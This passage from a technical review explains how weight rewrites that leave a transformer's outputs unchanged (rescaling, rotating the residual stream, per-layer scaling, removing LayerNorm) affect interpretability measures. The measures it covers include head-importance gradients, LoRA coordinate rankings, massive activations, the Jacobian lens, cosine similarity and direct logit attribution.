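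The remaining remedy is to zero-ablate the head and measure how much the logits change. This needs an extra run for each head, but the scale of the weights inside the head doesn't affect the result. In all 66 comparisons, ablation, the path-normalized score and balanced gradients each gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling.

Kim warns that balancing gives both versions of the network the same list of heads, but pruning by this list can still harm accuracy. In the four-round experiment, the balanced list did slightly worse than either raw list, which ended at 89.22 and 89.95 per cent. The stable scores can also rank the same head differently, since a head can have large gradients relative to its weights and still make little difference when removed.

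### Gradients that were never at risk

The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's input depends only on the function the model computes, so rewriting the weights without changing that function cannot change the gradient. Kim confirmed this on 32 images, where the input gradients before and after rescaling had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99998.

The best-known gradient score for attention heads is also safe. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξ_h, normally equal to 1, and measured how sensitive the loss is to it:

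I_h = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξ_h| = average of |f_h · ∂L/∂f_h|

Here f_h is the head's output. They used this score to remove up to 20 per cent of the heads in a translation model and 40 per cent in BERT without a noticeable loss of performance. Rescaling or mixing the weights inside a head leaves f_h, and therefore the score, unchanged. But moving a value bias into the layer's bias can change the score, because it is a first-order estimate of the effect of zero ablation, and f_h includes the constant k_h in the raw model.

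| Score for a head | Unchanged by rescaling a pair | Unchanged by any invertible mixing inside a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient norm | No | No |
| Path-normalized score | Yes | No |
| Gradient after canonical balancing | Yes | No |
| Quotient-space score | Yes | Yes |
| Ablation of the head's output | Yes | Yes |
| Head-mask gradient | Yes | Yes |

The mask gradient is still used. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applies it to a language model with 66 billion parameters, and *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines it with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention. *Optimal Hydra* (2026), on training models across many separate clients, uses raw weight gradients instead. It starts from the sum of a head's squared query, key and value gradients, then keeps only the value term because that term dominates the sum. Which term dominates depends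 partly on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying W_V by ten and dividing W_O by ten leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes the value term 100 times smaller.

### Coordinates of a low-rank adapter

Ablating attention heads avoids the problem because a head's output is the same in every version. That isn't true of the parts of a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model by training relatively few parameters. LoRA leaves a weight matrix as it is and adds an update ΔW = BA, where B has a small number r of columns and A has r rows. The update is a sum of r pieces, each a column of B times the matching row of A. Some methods rank these pieces to decide which to keep.

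For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A gives the same update. The pieces stay the same if and only if G just rescales or reorders the coordinates.

Suppose B and A are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The update is then also the identity, and each of its two pieces has a single nonzero entry, 1, so deleting the first piece changes the update by a matrix of norm 1. Now let G have rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). The columns of BG are (1, 0) and (10, 1), and the rows of G⁻¹A are (1, −10) and (0, 1). The pieces still add up to the identity, but the first now has rows (1, −10) and (0, 0), so deleting it changes the update by a matrix of norm 10.05. Kim proves that, for r of at least 2, deleting a given piece can change the update by any amount at or above the update's smallest nonzero singular value, which is 1 in this example.

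Rescaling alone changed the rankings in the six adapters that Kim trained. The top 12 coordinates before and after rescaling had a median overlap of 0.417 in one group of three adapters and 0.333 in the other. Pruning the lowest quarter of coordinates under each ranking gave median accuracy gaps between the two rankings of only 0.34 and 0.00 percentage points. The list of important coordinates can therefore change even when pruning by either list works about equally well. Claims about what a single coordinate of an adapter does need to state the basis used, unlike claims about the whole update.

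### What this means for explanations

An arbitrary ranking matters directly for pruning, because it determines which heads are removed. Most interpretability work on heads is less affected, because attention weights, whole-head ablation and direct logit attribution don't change under these rewrites. Some newer methods also start from the products of the paired weights. For example, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the query-key and value-output products as the standard description of a head, and *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses the query-key product to characterize what heads specialize in.

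The risk is greatest for claims that one head matters more than others because its weights have larger gradients. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the parts of GPT-Neo 125M that reproduce passages from its training data. They scored each weight matrix by the largest absolute gradient among its entries. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out, and they called the head a "memorization head".

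Multiplying that value matrix by a large enough c and dividing the head's output matrix by c would mean its gradient was no longer the largest, but the model would still reproduce the same passages. The gradients with respect to the head's value vectors, which Stoehr and colleagues also examined, would shrink by the same factor. Neither kind of gradient is therefore enough on its own to show that this head matters more than its neighbours.

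Their other evidence is stronger. The head attends mostly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and how common a token is, and rescaling does not change attention weights. Fine-tuning only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients made the model forget the passages, while fine-tuning a random 0.1 per cent did not. This is evidence that the high-gradient weights matter as a group, but it does not single out one head. Activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of the model, pointed to other components.

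The finding that head 2 attends to rare tokens therefore stands, but the head's special role in memorization is less certain. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a later study of memorization, describes the head as "strongly associated with memorization", but also describes verbatim memorization as distributed across many triggers in the text. A mask gradient or an ablation comparing this head with the others would be a better test of its role.

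### The precedent of sharp minima

In a similar dispute about why trained networks work on new data, one popular hypothesis was that they do so when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues replied in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that, under most definitions of flatness, a minimum can be made as sharp as one likes without changing the network's function.

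The same kind of rescaling can change how sharp a minimum of the loss appears. Multiplying the input of a rectifier, the function max(0, z), by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. The network's output therefore stays the same if the weights before the rectifier are multiplied by α and the weights after it are divided by α. In the two-weight example, suppose the correct output at x = 1 is 6 and the loss is (ab − 6)²/2. At a = 2 and b = 3 the loss is zero, and the second derivatives form the matrix with rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), whose largest eigenvalue is 13. At a = 20 and b = 0.3 the loss is still zero, but the largest eigenvalue is 400.09. By this measure the second minimum is about 30 times sharper, although both networks make the same predictions on all data.

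Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum fails for a different reason. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every minimum in the networks they considered, so it can't distinguish between them.

Researchers responded with measures of sharpness that rescaling doesn't change. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), these measures restored the link between flatness and good performance on new data. But *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports that such measures mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate, and that in several cases sharper minima did better on unfamiliar kinds of data.

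Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argued in *Hide & Seek* that existing measures of sharpness fail for transformers because they don't account for all the rewrites that attention allows. Da Silva and colleagues defined sharpness along curved paths that take these rewrites into account, and found that it correlated strongly with performance on new data in both text and image classification.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) acknowledges that sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that searches for flat regions using ordinary distances between weights, has kept producing better models. A quantity that depends on how the weights are scaled can still be useful when training keeps that scaling roughly fixed. This may also be why raw gradient rankings often work tolerably well on models that nobody has rescaled.

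## Rotating and rescaling the residual stream

Some mathematically equivalent rewrites of a network change the residual stream, unlike rescaling the paired matrices inside a head. These rewrites affect claims about what the stream's coordinates represent, how long its vectors are and how closely two of its directions align.

### Rotating every matrix that touches the stream

An orthogonal matrix R, one with RᵀR = I, rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the whole residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm and get the same output. Once the normalization scales sit in the weights that read from the stream, the rewrite is

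x_0' = R x_0

W_read' = W_read Rᵀ

W_write' = R W_write

W_U' = W_U Rᵀ

Here W_read is any matrix that takes its input from the stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_in), and W_write is any matrix whose output goes back into it (W_O and W_out). Output biases rotate the same way as W_write.

The proof goes layer by layer. If the stream entering a layer is R x, it has the same root mean square as x, so normalization turns it into R x / RMS(x). The reading matrix then computes W_read Rᵀ R x / RMS(x) = W_read x / RMS(x), as before. Attention weights and neuron activations therefore stay the same, and the layer writes R f instead of f. The new stream is R x + R f = R(x + f), so the next layer also receives a rotated version of its old input, and W_U Rᵀ undoes the rotation at the end. *ARO* (2026) points out that the same R must be applied to the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix, because they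 all share one running sum.

The scales have to move before the stream is rotated because each scale multiplies a particular coordinate. For example, the rotation from the first section turns the stream vector (3, 4) into (5, 0). Both vectors have a root mean square of 3.54. With γ = (2, 1), scaling and then rotating gives (6.8, −2.4)/3.54, while rotating and then scaling gives (10, 0)/3.54.

A model with LayerNorm allows only rotations that preserve the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as in van Nierop's count for GPT-2. Ashkboos and colleagues make any rotation possible by centring everything that writes to the stream and replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm, although strictly speaking this changes the model's architecture. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same conversion.

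François and Ravera list the dot products between the stream vectors of different tokens as invariants under rotation, so lengths and cosine similarities within a layer are also preserved. Rotation also preserves direct logit attribution, because the rotations of u_t and f_c cancel, but it does not preserve the values of individual coordinates.

### Massive activations without their coordinates

Researchers have nevertheless written a lot about single coordinates. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the subject back to a 2021 study of outlier dimensions in BERT-sized models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in LLaMA2-7B. For a short prompt, at most four of about 40,000 entries in the stream were enormous. The largest was about 2,622, while the median was 0.2. These entries always lay in coordinates 1415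 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues call an entry a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

They distinguish these entries from "outlier features", which are coordinates that are moderately large (above 6) at many tokens and layers. They count ten outlier features in LLaMA2-7B, and coordinates 1415 and 2533 are not among them.

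A suitable rotation removes such entries. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses one to store models at low precision, where a single huge entry forces all the others to be rounded coarsely. It rotates the stream with a randomized Hadamard matrix. Every entry of this matrix is ±1/√d, so the rotation spreads any single large entry evenly over all d coordinates. With this rotation and similar ones inside the layers, LLaMA2-70B ran in 4-bit arithmetic and kept 99 per cent of its accuracy on tasks without worked examples.

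LLaMA2-7B's stream has 4,096 coordinates, so the rotation would divide an entry of 2,622 by 64, the square root of 4,096, and put plus or minus 41 in every coordinate. Even if all four massive activations belonged to one token, they would add at most 85 to any coordinate. By the definition above, the rotated model should have no massive activations, although it makes the same predictions.

Sun and colleagues tested whether these four entries matter by setting them to zero at layer 2. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting the entries to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94 per cent. In the rotated model, zeroing coordinates 1415 and 2533 would remove only a tiny part of the same vector. Subtracting the stream's component along the rotated images of the two old axes,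 however, would damage performance just as the original zeroing did.

After a rotation, the finding therefore still holds in a different form, which is that the model depends on a very large and nearly constant vector at a few tokens. *SignRot* (2026) reports that a single coordinate holds 87 to 99.9 per cent of the squared length of such tokens in the first layer where they appear. A rotation spreads this squared length over all the coordinates but can't reduce it. *PrefixQuant* (2024) likewise describes rotation as evening out the coordinates within each token, which doesn't change how much longer the first token's vector is than its neighbours'.

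### Why large values lie along the axes

Large values in the residual stream of trained models tend to lie along the coordinate axes, which is odd if those axes are only a convention. A large feature in a random direction would contribute only about 1/√d of its length to each of the d coordinates, so a trained model's activations should look much the same before and after a random rotation.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. They measured the alignment by kurtosis, which compares the fourth power of the coordinates' deviations with their squares:

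K = mean of (x_i − μ)⁴ / [mean of (x_i − μ)²]²

The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector are close to normally distributed, which gives a kurtosis of 3. A vector with one nonzero entry among 1,280 has a kurtosis of about 1,278. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Kurtosis is useful here because rotation can change it. A high value shows that the axes are special, though a value of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't.

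Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm, an obvious possible cause of the outliers, with an RMSNorm that has one scale for all coordinates, and the outliers stayed. Rotating the trained model changed its loss by less than a different random seed would. This is evidence against another explanation, that the outliers arise because computers add numbers of different sizes more accurately when the large ones have their own coordinates.

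They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. In one, every layer used the same rotation. Its stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared when they viewed the activations in the coordinates of the layers' own weights. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation, and the tails almost disappeared even in those coordinates. Both models performed as well as the original. So the outliers appear in the coordinates of the weight matrices, and become large only when many layers share those coordinates.

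This left the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, adjusts the step for every weight separately:

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m and v are running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, m/√v is about 1 or −1 whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). Ignoring the minus sign, gradient descent moves along (3, 4) and Adam along (1, 1). In the rotated coordinates the gradient is (5, 0), so Adam moves along (1, 0), which in the old coordinates is (0.6, 0.8). Gradient descent moves along (5, 0), which is (3, 4) again.

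If two networks differ only by a rotation of the residual stream and train on the same data in the same order, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) keeps their outputs equal at every step, but Adam doesn't. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that SGD has this property in general, and *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) applies the result to the residual stream.

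Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause but did not say they had proved it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites them for this explanation but omits the caveat, which later experiments have largely made unnecessary.

In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same small model on children's stories with each optimizer. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared optimizers on GPT-2 and then built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam computes its averages. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model on a trillion tokens with Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole.

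| Experiment | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Caples and Neuhaus, 12 million parameters | Above 103 | About 3 (SGD with momentum) |
| Kaul and colleagues, GPT-2 | 140 | About 3 (SGD) |
| Kaul and colleagues, GPT-2 | 1,657 | 3.1 (OrthoAdam and a modified softmax) |
| Park and colleagues, 1.4 billion parameters | 1,822 | 3.04 (Muon and two other changes) |

These comparisons are not equally well controlled. Kaul and colleagues' SGD model also predicted text worst, so its low kurtosis could in principle reflect incomplete training. Caples and Neuhaus avoided this problem by training with SGD until it matched Adam's loss, which took about 16 times as many steps. OrthoAdam provides the strongest evidence because it keeps Adam's method, changes the coordinates and loses no performance. Park and colleagues changed three things at once, so their result shows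 that a large model can work without outliers but doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outlier coordinates help training by controlling how strongly normalization shrinks the other coordinates. It examined GPT-OSS, an open-weight model in which no stream entry exceeds 38.5, and found that coordinate 1572 is still the largest across many tokens. This explanation is compatible with attributing the outliers to Adam. A large entry shrinks the other coordinates by increasing the length of the vector, and a long vector in any direction would have the same effect. The benefit to training may therefore explain why the vector is long, while Adam may explain why it lies along an axis.

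The index 1415 is arbitrary even under Adam because, as Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Adam treats all coordinates alike under reordering and sign flips. Yao and colleagues ask whether a fact about weights recurs across training runs. By that standard, "Adam puts large directions on the axes" is a well-supported claim about training, while "coordinate 1415 is special" is a claim about one set of released weights.

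Singh also shows that a rewrite with no effect on a finished model can matter if training continues. Singh trained transformers that initially computed the same function but whose query and key matrices differed by a rotation inside each head. The models stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, their initially equal products W_Qᵀ W_K differed by 56 per cent in relative Frobenius norm. Rotating a model before fine-tuning it with Adam should therefore give a somewhat different model from fine-tuning it without the rotation.

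### A different scale at every depth

Rotation preserves the stream's length, but that length is also partly a convention. Dividing the embeddings and everything else that writes to the stream by 100 leaves an RMSNorm model's output the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to the divisor. LLaMA2-7B's largest entry would then be 26 instead of 2,622. It would no longer pass a threshold of 100, but it would still be about 13,000 times the median.

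Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, considers a scale that varies with depth. The argument concerns the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 for reading which words an intermediate layer's activations favour. For layer ℓ, with stream vector h_ℓ, one computes how small changes in h_ℓ change the final stream vector and averages the result into a matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

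The lens then treats J_ℓ h_ℓ as a final vector and reads it out with the model's own output step:

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the older logit lens, which reads an intermediate vector as though it were already the final one.

Now choose a positive number a_ℓ for each layer. If layer ℓ originally computes h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(norm(h_{ℓ−1})), scale its written output by a_{ℓ−1} and multiply the whole sum by a_ℓ/a_{ℓ−1}:

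h_ℓ' = (a_ℓ/a_{ℓ−1}) [a_{ℓ−1} h_{ℓ−1} + a_{ℓ−1} F_ℓ(norm(h_{ℓ−1}))] = a_ℓ h_ℓ

Normalization removes the factor before the next layer reads the stream, so the model computes the same function. The lens matrix changes to

J_ℓ' = (a_final/a_ℓ) J_ℓ

but J_ℓ' h_ℓ' = a_final J_ℓ h_ℓ, and the final normalization removes a_final. The readout therefore stays the same while the matrix behind it changes. If all the a_ℓ are equal, even the matrix stays the same.

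Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B, with a_ℓ equal to 1 below layer 20 and 2 from layer 20 on. The formula predicts that the lens matrix changes by a factor of 2/1 at layer 19 and 2/2 at layer 20. Its average diagonal entry changed by factors of 2.0000 and 1.0000 respectively. No logit changed by more than 0.000014, and the readout (a token's percentile rank in the vocabulary) changed by at most 0.000004. The check needed 32-bit arithmetic, because 16-bit rounding alone caused a drift of about 3 per cent.

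A plot of the size of J_ℓ against depth would show a sudden step between layers 19 and 20 of the altered model, and a reader might well mistake it for a stage in the model's processing. Mazaheri therefore excludes any quantity that depends on the size of the lens matrix. If a lens adds a learned bias, that bias must also be refitted after each rewrite, because it doesn't scale with the activation.

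The altered network has a different architecture from an ordinary transformer, which adds each layer's output to the stream with a weight of exactly one and has no place for the factor a_ℓ/a_{ℓ−1}. Mazaheri concedes this but replies that the argument depends only on the two networks computing the same function. That reply works for claims about what the model computes, but the difference in architecture matters somewhat when comparing standard transformers, because their shared design fixes the scale of one layer relative to the next.

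### Two stable measures, fifteen layers apart

A measure that rescaling doesn't change may still not determine where an effect occurs. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, a passage in one of 20 languages and a table that assigned letters to four of them. He or she asked the model for the letter of the passage's language or, as a control, whether the passage contained a question mark, and then measured how much higher the lens ranked the language's name when the task required identifying the language.

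Let n be the number of tokens that the lens ranks above the right one in a vocabulary of |V| = 248,320. Two of the measures were

R = 1 − n/(|V| − 1)

L = −log₁₀(1 + n)

The difference between the two prompts peaks at layer 26 when measured by R and at layer 41 when measured by L. The peaks fall at different layers because R and L weight changes in rank differently. Rescaling can't account for this, since neither measure depends on the scale of the stream. Moving from rank 100,000 to rank 50,000 adds 0.20 to R and 0.30 to L, while moving from rank 25 to rank 1 adds 0.0001 to R and 1.4 to L. In layers 40 to 44, 92 per cent of the percentile scores for the letter task already exceeded 0.999, so R could barely increase further.

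An experiment that didn't use the lens supports the later peak. Mazaheri replaced part of the stream with activations from a passage in another language and checked whether the model gave the letter for that language. The replacement had no detectable effect up to layer 33, a modest effect at layer 36 and a large one from layer 39 to 45. This measures where a replaced value can still affect the answer, which isn't quite the same as where the language becomes readable, but the result is hard to reconcile with an explanation centred on layer 26.

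The lens was also a poor guide to how much each part contributed to the answer. At layer 39, replacing the whole stream, the attention output or a single head moved L for the new language by 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63. The same replacements moved the model's preference for the matching answer by 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35. The three replacements look about equally important through the lens, but their effects on the answer differ by up to about sevenfold.

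### Angles between concept directions

Rotations and changes of scale both preserve the angle between two vectors in the same layer. At the output there is more freedom. If h is the final vector after normalization, the logit for token t is u_t · h. For any invertible matrix M, one can set

u_t' = M u_t and h' = M⁻ᵀ h

and every logit stays the same, because the two changes cancel in the dot product.

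Suppose two concepts have the output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final vector is (2, 5). The concepts' scores are 2 and 5, and the cosine of the angle between their directions is 0. If M leaves the first direction unchanged and sends the second to (1, 1), the final vector becomes (2, 3). The scores are still 1×2 = 2 and 1×2 + 1×3 = 5, but the cosine is now 1/√2, or about 0.71. Someone who used the cosine to judge whether the concepts were related would call them unrelated before the rewrite and similar after it.

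Most choices of M require an extra matrix between the final normalization and the unembedding, since only rotations pass back through the normalization. Stretching the coordinates doesn't require one, because the normalization scale γ in ordinary models already does this. For example, the unembedding rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but folding in γ = (3, 1) turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Whether two tokens' output directions look similar can therefore depend on whether the library that loaded the model folded in γ.

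Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) made the same point about recommendation systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. They studied linear models that predict users' choices from a product of two embedding matrices. If training penalizes only the size of the product, one can stretch a coordinate in one matrix and shrink it in the other without affecting the predictions or the penalty, but this can change the cosines between embeddings. In one case they found a solution in which every pair of different items had a cosine of zero. Penalizing the two matrices separately fixes the cosines, but their values are then determined by the penalty rather than the predictions. Weight decay also penalizes each matrix separately, so it may determine cosines in language models in a similar way.

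Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed a remedy for language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They represent a concept by the difference between the output directions of paired words, such as "king" and "queen". Taking differences also cancels any constant vector added to all the rows of W_U. They then look for an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are orthogonal. Their choice, the causal inner product, is

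⟨a, b⟩_C = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output directions over the vocabulary. Under the rewrite, Σ becomes M Σ Mᵀ, and the product stays the same:

(M a)ᵀ (M Σ Mᵀ)⁻¹ (M b) = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

In the example, suppose Σ is initially the identity. After the rewrite, Σ⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for the original vectors. Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change what a model does, transform by M⁻ᵀ instead of M, as activations do.

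This makes similarity independent of the choice of coordinates, but other measures of similarity would do so too. Park, Choe and Veitch give every word in the vocabulary equal weight when computing the covariance matrix. Weighting words by how often they occur would give a different matrix, whose inner product would be just as stable under M but would assign different angles. The case for their version rests on the claim that it makes independent concepts orthogonal, which they found to be roughly true in LLaMA-2-7B.

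### What models with the same outputs share

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, show that if two models give the same logits on every input, their final-layer vectors can differ only by a linear map. Suppose the final vectors h and h* have the same dimension d, the unembedding matrices W_U and W_U* both have rank d, and the vectors h for different inputs span the whole space. Equal logits mean that W_U* h* = W_U h. Because W_U* has full column rank, solving for h* gives a single matrix that turns h into h* for every input. That matrix must be invertible, since otherwise the second model's logits would span fewer dimensions than the first's. If the output layer has biases, the map can also include a constant shift. When the outputs agree only approximately, so do the aligned vectors, with an error that depends on how well-conditioned the unembedding is.

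Linear probes can therefore detect the same properties in both models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of coordinates trained to recognize, say, whether a text is in French. If the hidden vectors are multiplied by M⁻ᵀ, multiplying the probe's weights by M gives the same score on every input. The angle between two probes can change, and so can the number of coordinates a probe uses. Lee and Kondor confirmed that probes restricted to a few coordinates, or a few products of coordinates, can fail after a change of coordinates even though full probes still work.

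Lee and Kondor also describe what models share when their hidden vectors have different dimensions. If a set of probes reads only the first two of three coordinates, vectors that differ only in the third get the same scores. Lee and Kondor treat such vectors as one point. They prove that if two models' probes give the same family of scores across inputs, a unique linear map matches the resulting spaces. They used an approximate version of this match to move safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples from Mistral.

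The result about equal outputs covers only the final layer, which is one linear step from the logits. Nonlinear attention and MLP layers lie between earlier layers and the output, so two models can make identical predictions on every input even when no linear map connects their intermediate activations.

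## Crediting components when the final normalization rescales them all

The credit a component gets can depend on a convention even when the weights stay the same. Every component contributes to the divisor of the final normalization, so anyone who splits a logit into one term per component must choose whether to hold that divisor fixed or recompute it when removing a component. Both calculations are exact, but they assign different credit to the components.

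### Two components and one divisor

Suppose component a writes (0, 3), component b writes (4, 0), and the final step divides their sum by its length. The sum is (4, 3), which has length 5. If a token's readout direction is (1, 0), its logit is 4/5 = 0.8.

Direct logit attribution freezes the divisor at 5. Component a then gets 0/5 = 0 and b gets 4/5 = 0.8, which add up to the logit. An alternative is to remove each component in turn and recompute the length. Without a, the stream is (4, 0) and the logit is 1, so a had an effect of −0.2. Without b, the stream is (0, 3) and the logit is 0, so b had an effect of 0.8. These effects add up to 0.6.

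Let z be the logit, d_c the frozen credit of component c, and S and S' the divisors before and after the removal. Leaving aside the constant from the LayerNorm bias,

removal effect of c = (S/S') d_c − (S/S' − 1) z

For a, S/S' is 5/4, which gives 0 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.2. For b, the ratio is 5/3, but b's credit equals the whole logit, so the two changes cancel. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a version that also covers replacing a component's output with something other than zero.

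Another method lets the divisor vary but considers only tiny changes. It credits each component with the dot product of its output and the logit's gradient. The gradient at (4, 3) is (0.072, −0.096), so a gets −0.288 and b gets 0.288. These credits always sum to zero, because scaling the whole stream doesn't change the normalized vector. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves the corresponding result for any differentiable loss computed from the normalized stream.

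| Treatment of the divisor | Credit for a | Credit for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recomputed after each removal | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Variable, for tiny changes only | −0.288 | 0.288 | 0 |

### The gap in GPT-2, with and without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues measured how much the first two accounts differ in GPT-2 small. For every attention head, they compared the frozen credit with the removal effect, which they calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the divisor, leaving the later layers unchanged. They measured both on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49.07 per cent of the average removal effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent.

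The term "direct effect" is confusing because Baroni and colleagues use it for the recomputed quantity, while Rushing and Nanda use it for the frozen credit.

The percentage also depends on the convention used for centring the logits. By the formula above, the frozen credit minus the removal effect is (S/S' − 1)(z − d_c), which depends on the logit. Centring the unembedding shifts every logit equally, so it can change this difference. Rushing and Nanda centre the logits before measuring, so such shifts don't affect their results.

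The gap should disappear in the versions of GPT-2 from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant equal to its average value, and fine-tuned the model to adapt. Replacing all the standard deviations at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time, starting with the LayerNorms in front of the MLP layers and ending with the final one. They also penalized standard deviations that differed between token positions. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact.

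The gap was 57.85 per cent in the control and 0.00 per cent in the version without LayerNorm. The second figure must be zero because a constant divisor makes S/S' equal to 1. The control shows that fine-tuning alone did not remove the gap.

Kanavalau and colleagues later removed LayerNorm by using a single gate to fade out every divisor together and a penalty to hold the final stream near a fixed scale. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on OpenWebText, the fine-tuning data, for all four sizes of GPT-2.

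| Model | Control with LayerNorm | No LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues | No LayerNorm, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

The increase in loss is small, but Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not reduce it. Their XL model also failed badly on a few sequences from The Pile, a broader collection of text. Those sequences raised its average loss on the collection to 130.2, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Kanavalau and colleagues' XL model had an average loss of 2.65 on the same collection. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extends the method to a GPT-2-scale model with a different attention function, raising the loss by only 0.0087.

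Surprisingly, removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Activation patching swaps each activation in a separate run, and attribution patching estimates the effect of each swap by multiplying the change in the activation by a gradient. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of the error in this estimate, because the gradient misses any change along the direction of the stream. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts that GPT-2 small should complete with the correct one of two names. The error was about the same without LayerNorm, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that the model's other nonlinear steps are probably responsible.

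Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, did find a benefit from freezing the divisor, which they do only when computing gradients. They scored their method by how much a prediction weakened when they deleted the input tokens with the most credit. Without the freeze, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.36 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on yes-or-no questions, but rose on five of six datasets for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The GPT-2 experiment tested one replacement at a time, while deleting many tokens tests their joint effect, so these results don't contradict it.

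### What an altered model shows about the original

Unlike folding or rotation, removing LayerNorm changes the function the model computes. The experiment shows that a model of GPT-2's size can predict text almost as well with a constant divisor. It doesn't show which account of the original model was right. The two accounts agree in the altered model only because it lacks the rescaling that makes them differ.

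Baroni and colleagues suggest using the altered models as stand-ins for the originals, but cautiously, because their internals are similar but not identical. In GPT-2 medium with LayerNorm, the first token's stream vector grows to a length of about 3,600. Without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500. The share of heads that put at least 30 per cent of their attention on the first token also falls, from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent. A head that plays a certain role in the altered model may play the same role in the original, but this still has to be tested in the original.

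### Neurons that act through the divisor

Component a in the example has a frozen credit of zero, but it makes the model less confident. Suppose the vocabulary has only one other token, with readout direction (−1, 0). The logits are 0.8 and −0.8 with a, and 1 and −1 without it, so a lowers the first token's probability from 88 to 83 per cent. Explaining the difference between the two logits doesn't reveal this effect, since a's frozen credit for the difference is also zero.

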